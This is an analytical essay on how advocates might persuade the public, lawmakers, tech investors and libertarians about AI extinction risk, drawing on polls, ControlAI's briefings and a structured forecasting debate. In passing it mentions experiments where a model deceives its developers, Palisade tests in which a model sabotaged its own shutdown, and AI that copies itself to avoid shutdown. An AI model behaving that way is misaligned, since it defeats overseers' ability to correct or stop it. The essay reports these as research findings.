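Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, doubts that such institutions would stay meaningfully private. He examines a proposal for independent verification organisations, in which a government would set safety goals and license private bodies to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies that volunteered would gain a better reputation and sometimes legal protection. But the verifiers would depend on the state for access to secret systems and for the power to demand information and revoke certificates. They would also charge fees to the companies they judge, as credit-rating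 agencies do.

Stout prefers banning specific kinds of misuse and perhaps checking the identity of customers who want the most dangerous capabilities, as banks do with new clients. He also wants defensive AI to spread as widely as possible. Customer checks could stop a terrorist from using a model to plan an attack, but they wouldn't stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes during a test, before it has any customers.

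Five weeks after Stout published his criticism on 5 May 2026, the federal government issued its order restricting Anthropic's models. Ball's prediction that the state would step in looks sound, and the order suggests that libertarians who deny every catastrophic risk may have little say in how it intervenes. It is less certain that his remedy would work, because officials who cite national security can overrule a private verifier as easily as they overruled Anthropic.

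## The argument for addressing the public, and whether these groups can be persuaded

Ball wants people who distrust the state to admit that AI could cause a catastrophe, so that they can help limit the government's response. Advocates who fear extinction would welcome that admission, but they disagree about how hard to work for it, and some would rather talk to people who have never thought about the subject.

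### Ruthenis's case for the public

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), argued in February 2025 that advocates should address the public. He starts from the idea that people are easiest to persuade while they know little about a subject. AI researchers, American officials and people who debate technology online once knew little about AI risk, and advocates convinced many of them. By 2025, he thinks, everyone in these groups who cared about the question had made up their mind, and only an AI disaster that killed millions would change the remaining doubters' minds. Most of the public had not yet decided. He expects that if ordinary people learned of the danger, their alarm would put pressure on the US government and give politicians a reason to promise action.

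The conclusion depends on every step of the argument. If people are easy to alarm but politicians ignore them, informing the public achieves little. If experts are still open to evidence, giving up on them wastes an opportunity. Polls can show whether the public is worried, and whether AI bills pass or fail can show if that worry changes laws. The claim that informed people have stopped listening matters most for investors and libertarians.

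Ruthenis does not discuss tech investors or libertarians as groups. His description fits Andreessen and Verdon, who have argued about AI risk in public for years and have probably heard every standard argument. It fits most venture partners less well. Few of the investors in Reframe Venture's survey thought their own firm was good at assessing AI risk. Many investors may therefore be more like the public than like Andreessen, in that they have heard that some people fear AI but have never examined why.

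Critics also doubted that experts had closed their minds, because the arguments so far might have been weak. For example, experiments in which a model deceives its developers often rely on carefully engineered prompts, so a researcher can reasonably wait for something closer to a real case. Better evidence should emerge as AI systems become more like the ones people fear. Field's survey supports the critics, because most of the experts who replied knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence and so are unlikely to have considered and rejected that argument.

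### Public pressure and MIRI's campaign

Holly Elmore, an American who campaigns for an indefinite worldwide pause on AI development, argued for public outreach in 2023 without assuming that experts could not be persuaded. She distinguishes an "inside game", in which advocates work with companies and officials, from an "outside game", in which they put pressure on them. Her model is the animal welfare movement. One charity praises the meat producer Tyson Foods for investing in alternatives to slaughter, while another campaigns against it. The hostile campaign gives Tyson more reason to cooperate with the friendly charity. Similarly, independent testers need an AI company's permission to examine its models, but the company might ask for the tests itself if enough people distrusted it.

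Elmore adds that if advocates stay silent, the public will hear about AI mainly from the industry. She prefers the word "pause" to "alignment" because people can understand it without technical knowledge. Her evidence comes from movements such as the campaigns to abolish slavery and to win women the vote. She accepts that historians cannot prove how much the campaigners contributed. People also remember successful movements better than failed ones, so a list of famous victories makes campaigning look more reliable than it is.

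The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has made a similar choice with its own budget. It spent two decades mainly on technical research. According to its 2024 strategy update, it shifted its focus in 2023 to seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and to explaining its reasons to a broad audience. Duleba (2024) stated in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

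MIRI's biggest effort was Yudkowsky and Soares's book, written for both decision-makers and ordinary readers. According to MIRI (2025), the book reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list, interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares received millions of views, and several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI also acknowledged that it was too early to judge the book's effect, and that its goal was an adequate response to the danger, not media coverage. It planned to hire someone to measure which arguments work. For 2026, it projected spending about $3.2 million on outreach, out of a budget of about $8 million. Even with a bestseller, it raised just over $1.8 million of the $4.4 million it had asked donors for.

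The two audiences are hard to separate in practice. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), an update from June, lists an article in the political newspaper The Hill alongside a video of Soares that went viral on TikTok. MIRI's favourite moment came at a debate held for the public, when the moderator, the famous astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, declared his support for a treaty banning superintelligence.

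### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI, a non-profit with fewer than 15 staff, has taken a third route by approaching politicians. It asks for meetings, tells them directly that superintelligent AI could cause extinction, and invites them to support regulation publicly. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries, many of whom had never heard of the danger.

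Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, disagrees with Ruthenis about officials. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most politicians and most of the public have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He thinks policy organisations worry too much about respectability because they mistake a lack of information for resistance. If he is right, Ruthenis's principle that uninformed people are the easiest to persuade is a reason to talk to legislators.

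The best numbers come from Britain. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes briefing more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. A year later, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures on its statement, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting went on to sign. Roughly three full-time staff did this work, and they started with no contacts in Parliament.

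lgonza and a co-author compared this with eight other British campaigns. The closest match, a climate group called Zero Hour, gained the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's rate works out at 94 a year. The authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they gave ControlAI the opportunity to comment on their draft. They declare the conflict of interest.

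The figures probably overstate how persuasive the briefings are. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI are likely to be more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation. The statement is also milder than ControlAI's own aim of prohibiting superintelligence. Its signatories recognise the risk of extinction and describe superintelligence as a threat to national security, but they ask only that the government keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Thirty-two of them sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, which don't vote on Westminster's bills. By contrast, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law won the support of 412 MPs, and the law passed within three and a half years. That campaign had about three to seven times as many staff working on Parliament as ControlAI.

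ControlAI's supporters have also written to politicians, which allows a rough comparison between emails and meetings. More than 10,000 emails from British subscribers led directly to an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Meetings produced about one signature for every two politicians who were not already supporters. The comparison understates the effect of the emails if they made other politicians more willing to accept a meeting, but it suggests that even when the public is informed, someone still has to meet politicians to turn its concern into a specific commitment.

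Politicians who change their minds after one conversation may later be persuaded to change them back. Official records show at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one between ministers and ControlAI. Ministers decide which bills the government proposes, while most of ControlAI's signatories are ordinary members of Parliament. In March 2026 some of them proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not considered it by early May.

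ControlAI has less evidence of success in the United States, where most of the investors and libertarians live. It has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 but has published no equivalent of the British success rate. American legislators seem willing to discuss the subject. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House discussion in April at which members of both parties expressed widely varying fears. One Republican worried that an AI system might refuse to let American forces use lethal action because it judged the action immoral, which is nearly the opposite of wanting AI to have more safeguards.

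### Comparing the audiences

Effective altruists often compare charitable causes by their scale, how neglected they are and how tractable they are (how much good extra work would do). One effective altruist has applied these criteria to audiences for AI safety, and the first three rows of the table show that comparison. The last two rows apply the criteria to investors and libertarian organisations, which the original comparison did not cover. All the ratings are judgements, not measurements.

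| Audience | Scale | Neglect | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | High, but acts mainly through politicians | High | Uncertain: easy to inform, but the effect on policy is unclear |
| Policymakers | High and direct | Medium | Medium to high for those who can get a meeting |
| Staff at leading AI companies | Very high per person | Low | Low, because competition limits what they can do |
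| Tech investors | High for a few large donors and investors, low for most | Medium | Low for changing investments, uncertain for donations |
| Libertarian organisations | Medium, through the arguments they supply | High | Uncertain, and dependent on the remedy |

Staff at AI companies are the most relevant precedent for investors. Many of them know the arguments well and keep working because a competitor would otherwise overtake their company. An investor who sells a stake in an AI company faces the same problem, since somebody else will usually buy it. Information alone can't solve this problem. An investor's political spending is harder to replace, so persuading one to stop funding a campaign against regulation could matter more than persuading one to sell shares.

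Libertarian organisations have less money at stake than tech investors and publish their reasons, which makes it easier to find out what would change their minds. Few advocates seem to argue with them in terms of consent or individual rights. But a think tank's supporters may expect it to oppose regulation, so its staff could face consequences for agreeing with advocates.

Outreach to investors can be worthwhile even if it rarely succeeds. If an advocate meets 100 wealthy investors and only one starts giving $10 million a year to AI safety, that donor would provide more than MIRI's projected budget for 2026. Venture investors also accept many failures in their own funds for the sake of a few large successes. But the 1% success rate in this example is an assumption. Nobody has published a rate for meetings with investors, and it could be zero. Tallinn shows that such a donor can exist, but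 Yudkowsky's essays persuaded him before there was an AI boom to profit from.

### A structured debate between the concerned and the sceptical

The most careful test of whether informed doubters change their minds took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which published the findings in March 2024 as *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at a charitable foundation and other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and two were experts.

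The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
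| The same, after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics hardly moved, and many participants did not attribute their changes of view to the debate at all. This supports Ruthenis, but only for people like these participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly. That left out people in the middle, who might have been easier to persuade. The sample was also small, and the debate took place before AI agents could do long tasks on their own. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the work in a peer-reviewed journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

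The sceptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work within the century, but they thought the world would change slowly and that killing everyone would remain difficult. The concerned group thought that more intelligent species tend to drive less intelligent ones to extinction. The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Telling such sceptics that AI is improving quickly would therefore not address their doubts.

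Participants also searched for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself independently and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

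Evidence can hardly close such a gap, even when everyone is reasonable. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who starts at 0.12% should move to about 1.2%, and someone who starts at 20% should move to about 71%. Both have reacted correctly, but they now disagree by 70 percentage points instead of 20. To bring the sceptic to 10%, the result would have to be more than 90 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't.

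The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would do more to change their minds than theory would. Palisade's experiments, in which a model sabotaged its own shutdown, were a partial demonstration, but no one appears to have published a follow-up asking these sceptics about them. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* summarises an earlier and larger tournament run by the same institute, in which superforecasters gave only a 9.7% chance to advances on AI benchmarks that had happened by September 2025. That should make them less confident about the pace of progress, but it is less relevant to whether capable AI would kill anyone.

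Participants in both groups would also have learned a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. This suggests that in a community as closely connected as venture capital, one respected investor who became worried might persuade more colleagues than another technical paper would.

### Solution aversion

Some people may doubt a risk because they dislike the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this explanation in four studies, mostly about Republicans and the environment. In one experiment, some participants read that the remedy for climate change was taxation or government regulation, while others read that it was new technology promoted through the free market. According to IFLScience, 22% of Republicans who read about regulation agreed that temperatures would rise as much as climate scientists expected, compared with 55% of those who read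 about the free market.

The forecast was the same in both cases, and the remedy has no bearing on how much the planet will warm. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, reports that the remedy also affected how readily Republicans accepted that people were causing climate change, and that people who supported free markets tended to be more sceptical about air pollution too. Liberals reacted similarly. In the study of crime, supporters of gun control were more sceptical about the problem when the proposed solution conflicted with their views.

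The samples were small. Duke Today (2014) reports between 120 and 188 participants for each experiment, only some of whom were Republicans. If, for illustration, 20 Republicans read each version, the true difference could plausibly be from about 5 to 61 percentage points. The experiments also measured what people said soon after reading a text, so they don't show that anyone kept the new belief for a month or supported a policy because of it.

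The libertarians whom Ball accuses of denying the catastrophic risks look like good candidates for solution aversion. But someone can dislike regulation and also have good reasons to doubt the danger. To help separate the two, researchers could give investors or libertarians the same evidence about AI, then tell half that the remedy is a licensing office and the other half that it is stronger liability in the courts. If belief in the danger differed between the halves, solution aversion would explain at least part of the doubt. No published experiment appears to have tried this.

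### Who changed their minds in 2025 and 2026

Ruthenis made his argument in the same month that Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". American officials did seem to have made up their minds. About a year later, as Platformer reported, a more capable new model had led the administration to reconsider, and in June 2026 it restricted Anthropic's models. Officials had changed course without a disaster that killed millions. But they seem to have done so because of a new product, after years of argument had failed to persuade them, so the episode is better evidence for waiting for helpful events than for giving more briefings.

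Other Republicans had begun to worry earlier. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* described the shift in June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Senator Josh Hawley fought the ban, as did Senator Rand Paul, who is known for his libertarian views. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

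Paul's vote against a federal ban on state laws doesn't show that he, a libertarian, had come to fear extinction. He may have wanted states to make their own decisions, which was the ground on which seventeen Republican governors objected to the ban. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator who otherwise favoured light regulation, wanted to keep a law protecting children. Some of these politicians may never have thought about existential risk.

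In May 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, asked him to test and approve the most powerful models before release. They were asking for licensing, one of the heavier forms of control. The investors in Trump's coalition had not joined them. Woolf describes a split between technology libertarians such as Andreessen and Thiel and the nationalist populists who had supported Trump from the start.

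Documented conversions among investors are much rarer. The head of Bridgewater and Michael Burry both spoke of AI as a threat to humanity in September 2026, but neither is a venture investor, and nothing published shows that an advocate persuaded them. Some famous people have moved away from concern about AI risk, including Altman and Thiel, who once donated to Yudkowsky's institute. Private changes of mind would not appear in this record, and an investor with shares to sell has good reason to keep quiet about them.

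OpenAI's conduct changed more clearly. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that in September 2026 the company said it would lobby Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". The company may have become more worried, or it may have wanted rules that suit large developers. Either way, its investors now own part of a company that asks for regulation, whatever their own views.

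### Money, remedies and honest disagreement

Investors and libertarians could doubt the danger because of financial interest, dislike of the remedy or honest disagreement, and each reason calls for different outreach. One person may have all three reasons.

Investors have a financial reason to believe that AI is safe. If that is the main reason they doubt the risk, better arguments will rarely help, and advocates should try to change what is profitable, for instance through liability laws or public pressure on companies. But money can't be the whole explanation. The founders whom Broockman and colleagues surveyed also opposed regulation of industries in which they had no stake, and Tallinn fears AI while owning shares in the companies that build it.

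Dislike of the remedy is a more plausible explanation for libertarians, whose political views rule out many of the usual proposals. This suggests that advocates should discuss the remedy before the risk, and start with one libertarians can accept. They could begin with Nozick's argument about imposing danger on people without their consent, or with Hanson's proposal for extra damages when an accident resembles the start of an AI takeover. MIRI can't honestly do this, because it believes that nothing less than a worldwide halt will prevent extinction. An organisation that regards a halt as one option among several has more room to negotiate.

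The structured debate is the best evidence for honest disagreement. Its superforecasters had no obvious stake in AI companies' profits, and they studied the arguments for longer than almost any investor is likely to. The venture capitalist Roger McNamee is another example. He sees no way for "a thing that applies statistical processes to stored data" to cause an existential catastrophe, except by putting everyone out of work and provoking a revolution. Loyalty to the industry or dislike of rules can't easily explain his opinion, because he condemned the AI industry's exaggerated promises and American business's freedom from regulation when he spoke to Woolf.

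People like McNamee need evidence about the step they doubt. A description of how a language model becomes an agent that can use software and pursue a goal would be more relevant to him than a list of famous scientists who are worried. Some honest sceptics will remain unconvinced, and they may be right. Advocates who assume every doubter is greedy or afraid of government give these sceptics no reason to listen and cannot learn from them.

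Of the three explanations, honest disagreement has the most direct support in studies of AI risk. Experiments on other topics support solution aversion. Financial interest is easy to suspect but hard to separate from the beliefs that led someone to invest in AI. An advocate can often find out which explanation applies by asking what the person would think about the risk if the remedy had no drawbacks, and what evidence would change their mind.

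### Framing the danger for investors and conservatives

Persuasion changes what someone believes, while framing changes which of their existing beliefs they apply to an issue. Telling a conservative that AI could escape human control is an attempt to persuade them. Adding that conservatives protect what earlier generations built is framing, because it connects the danger to something they already value.

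AE Studio, a technology company that also researches alignment, made its case to Republican politicians before the 2024 election. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, which it published that November, argues that preventing extinction is conservative in the most basic sense. Its staff explained how little anyone understands about the inner workings of AI models, then described weak security at American laboratories and Chinese theft of their secrets. They asked for a large research programme like the Manhattan Project and avoided asking for restrictions. They report that many listeners became worried and began to suggest solutions themselves.

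Solution aversion would predict this, since the remedy was research rather than regulation. But AE Studio gives only its impressions. It doesn't say how many people it met or how many changed their minds, and it had no comparison group that heard a different message. It also acknowledges that it does the kind of research it asked the government to fund. The essay suggests that people who think like Andreessen could start funding alignment research, but it doesn't name anyone who had done so.

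In early 2025 AE Studio began presenting alignment in a way that should appeal to investors. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* argues that policymakers and investors hear the word "safety" and think of delays and lost customers. It compares alignment to solar power, whose cost fell from $100 a watt in the 1970s to less than 30 cents. Its main example is training with human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make models less harmful and which companies adopted because it made their products better. AE Studio also published nearly the same text under the title *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, with solar power replaced by the F-16 fighter jet. Military leaders had at first dismissed the jet's designers as naive.

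Changing the comparison to suit the reader is harmless if the underlying claim, that safety is profitable, is true. It is true of some safety work, because customers want AI that follows instructions, but companies already have a commercial reason to do that work. Outreach matters most where safety requires extra money or time, but an investor who supports alignment because it is profitable has no reason to support it when it is unprofitable. The clean energy essay concedes that the methods it praises are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems. One reader also warned that companies could collect subsidies for alignment by relabelling their ordinary research.

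Appeals to national strength carry another risk. A politician who is told that AI is dangerous mainly because China might steal it may conclude that America should build it faster. AE Studio itself wants the United States to lead in both capabilities and safety, a position much closer to Andreessen's than to MIRI's.

Populist conservatives have responded to nearly the opposite message. The letter to Trump, which the group Humans First organised, objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, according to Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's programme, told Woolf that building a machine greater than the human mind was among the most blasphemous things anyone could attempt. At the National Conservatism conference in September 2025, a psychology professor asked the audience to treat the developers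 of superintelligence as traitors to their country and their faith. He had found that many people seemed strangely unconcerned about extinction, so he spent most of his talk on how superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if everyone survived.

Ruthenis shares many of technology enthusiasts' hopes, including the end of ageing and a far richer civilisation. He suggests telling them that current AI methods are a poor way to get there because they will probably kill everyone first, then offering other ambitions, such as making people more intelligent or designing AI that its makers can understand. This avoids asking accelerationists to give up on progress, but Ruthenis expects most such attempts to fail or do harm, and still considers the public a better audience.

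A message that persuades one of these audiences may repel another. Many accelerationists want to surpass human limits, which Allen considers blasphemous. An investor who might have funded alignment research is unlikely to do so after being called a traitor. Advocates can tailor a private conversation to the listener, but any of these groups may come across a speech or article. Separate organisations could address different audiences, as Elmore's animal charities do, provided they don't contradict one another about the facts or what they want governments to do.

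## What the public thinks about AI risk and what changes its mind

Ruthenis recommended addressing the public in early 2025 partly because most people had not yet made up their minds about AI. By autumn 2026, most Americans had formed an opinion and were worried, but few ranked AI among the issues that mattered most to their vote. Advocates may therefore gain more by getting people who are already worried to act than by alarming more people.

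### The polls of autumn 2026

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), while 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to give high importance to keeping AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China, the goal that Andreessen puts first.

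Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults on almost the same days, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for the widely quoted total of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

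Many of the 73% probably had something other than a machine takeover in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. In the same poll, 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it. MIRI's proposed worldwide halt therefore has less support than the headline figure suggests, though 30% is a lot for such a drastic measure.

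Reuters and Ipsos surveyed registered voters over the six days ending on 5 October. They found that 62% worried AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, and 84% thought it threatened American workers (商傳媒, *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待*, 2026).

These polls were typical. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, and finds that more people were negative about AI than positive in every one. Each survey randomly sampled between 1,320 and 3,488 people from the population. In Pew's June survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

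### Parties and countries

Democrats were usually more worried than Republicans. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The gap had been much smaller at the end of May, when YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought so. The two pollsters recruit people differently, which may explain part of the change. But the gap between liberals and conservatives also widened in YouGov's own polling on extinction. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

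Three years of warnings thus seem to have alarmed mainly one side, which is an early sign of polarisation. Conservatives still worry, however. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Republican voters supported stricter government regulation of AI, as did 80% of Democrats. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, against 53% of Democrats.

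Americans are also gloomier about AI than most of the world. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026). These general feelings reveal little about views on extinction risk, since someone can like a translation app and still fear superintelligence. But a campaign for an international treaty would need support in many countries where AI is popular.

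The link between use and fear also appears among individuals. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using AI may make people take it more seriously, or people who follow technology news may be more likely both to try the tools and to hear the warnings.

### How wording moves the answers

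When a survey offers a middle option, fewer people choose either end. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Only 9% chose the positive answer, and Gallup found the same share in a survey that also offered a middle answer. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, with no middle option, and 34% said more good. An advocate could accurately quote the 9%, and an AI company the 34%.

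Adding "not sure" as an answer has a different effect. It seems to draw people without a firm view away from "about right". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that offered this answer. In that survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. The share who said "too quickly" was almost the same as AP-NORC found seven months later.

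That comparison also shows that the September warnings from AI company staff did little to create this opinion, which was already as common in February. Quinnipiac's results barely changed either. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did.

"Concerned" can describe how likely people think an event is or how terrible it would be, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can honestly answer "very concerned". Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially" also makes agreement easier. When pollsters ask how likely extinction is, fewer people sound alarmed. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would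 end the human race, though the question did not name AI.

| What the pollster asked about | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Worry that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 62% worried |
| How likely AI is to wipe out humanity | YouGov, 2023 | 44% at least somewhat likely |
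| Concern that a technology will end the human race | YouGov, March 2026 | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | Jain, May and June 2026 | 27% likely |

AI is a technology, so the share of people concerned that a technology will end the human race (41%) should be at least as high as the figures for AI alone. It is much lower, probably because a named danger is easier to imagine. The gap may also be partly because "threaten" is weaker than "end" and the September warnings came between the two polls. In the 2023 poll, a quarter of Americans also thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, so these answers are not careful forecasts.

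Headlines can exaggerate poll results further. Landymore (2026) covered a Politico poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), probably describing the same poll, reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk", and few people who call a risk moderate are terrified of it.

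How a poll recruits people also affects its results. Roser left out polls that anyone can volunteer to join, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, it found 3%. YouGov also uses volunteers but adjusts their answers to resemble the population, so its trends over time are more trustworthy than any single figure.

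### Opinion and salience

An opinion is what people tell a pollster, while salience is how much the issue is on their minds when they vote or contact officials. Suppose 64 of every 100 voters think AI is developing too fast, but 60 of those 64 choose a candidate because of food prices. A politician who ignores AI then risks losing only four of those 100 votes.

In The Argument's poll, which ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% of voters thought extinction by AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. Most voters who named AI must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

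Other measures from before September were similar. In July, when Gallup (2026) asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, fewer than 0.5% mentioned the advance of computers or technology. In an April survey of senior congressional staffers, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, and 93% expected inflation to be.

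By October, AI appeared to matter much more. EconoTimes reports that in an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote.

| Date in 2026 | Poll and question | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Punchbowl News: voters' top three issues, as congressional staff saw them | 6% (with data centres) | Inflation 93% |
| May to June | Jain: voters' own top two issues | 6% | |
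| July | Gallup: country's most important problem, in people's own words | Under 0.5% (technology) | |
| October | EconoTimes, on AP-NORC: among the most important issues in their vote | 35% | Economy 85% |
| October | EconoTimes, on Gallup: extremely important to their vote for Congress | 30% (building data centres) | Iran 47% |

The 6% and 35% figures for AI's importance aren't comparable, because The Argument's respondents could pick only two issues, while AP-NORC's could evidently pick many. AP-NORC's shares for the economy, the cost of living, health care, the Iran war and AI add up to 337%, so the average respondent chose more than three of those five issues. The table doesn't include results for the same question from both before and after September, so it doesn't show how large any rise was.

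AI again trailed other issues when voters had to be more selective. In October, CNBC asked 1,000 registered voters for the most important issues facing the country. Political Wire's *Corruption Is Now the Top Voter Issue* (2026) lists the leading answers as government corruption (36%), food prices (34%), and petrol prices and protecting democracy (23% each). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led Gallup's list. AI had not displaced older worries either. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that the importance of inflation reached a new high in early October, a month after the warnings.

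Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think people ignore the danger because they don't yet see it in their own lives. Jain compares this to the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights in America. Polls had shown that overturning Roe would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will bring AI to the public's attention. People would have to survive the crisis for it to have that effect.

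Worries about jobs and electricity are already closer to people's daily lives. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed building an AI data centre in their own community. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. These worries may get people interested in AI risk, but their remedies differ from those for existential risk. Blocking a data centre may only move it to another town, and a rule protecting programmers' jobs would not stop a laboratory from losing control of a system.

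### What worries AI researchers

Some critics of public campaigns reply that the people who know AI best don't share the fear of extinction. Their best evidence is a University College London survey that ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses from the 99,516 people emailed, all of whom had recently written papers on AI. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

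The 3% figure understates concern about control. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the full list of categories, including existential risk at 3.4%, alignment and control at 4.0%, advanced AI at 2.0% and disempowerment at 1.0%. The team could give each answer up to three categories, so the combined share is between 4.0% and 10.4%. At the upper end, it would be about as large as the share for malicious use. The response rate was only 7.6%, and the survey took place before AI agents could work for hours without supervision.

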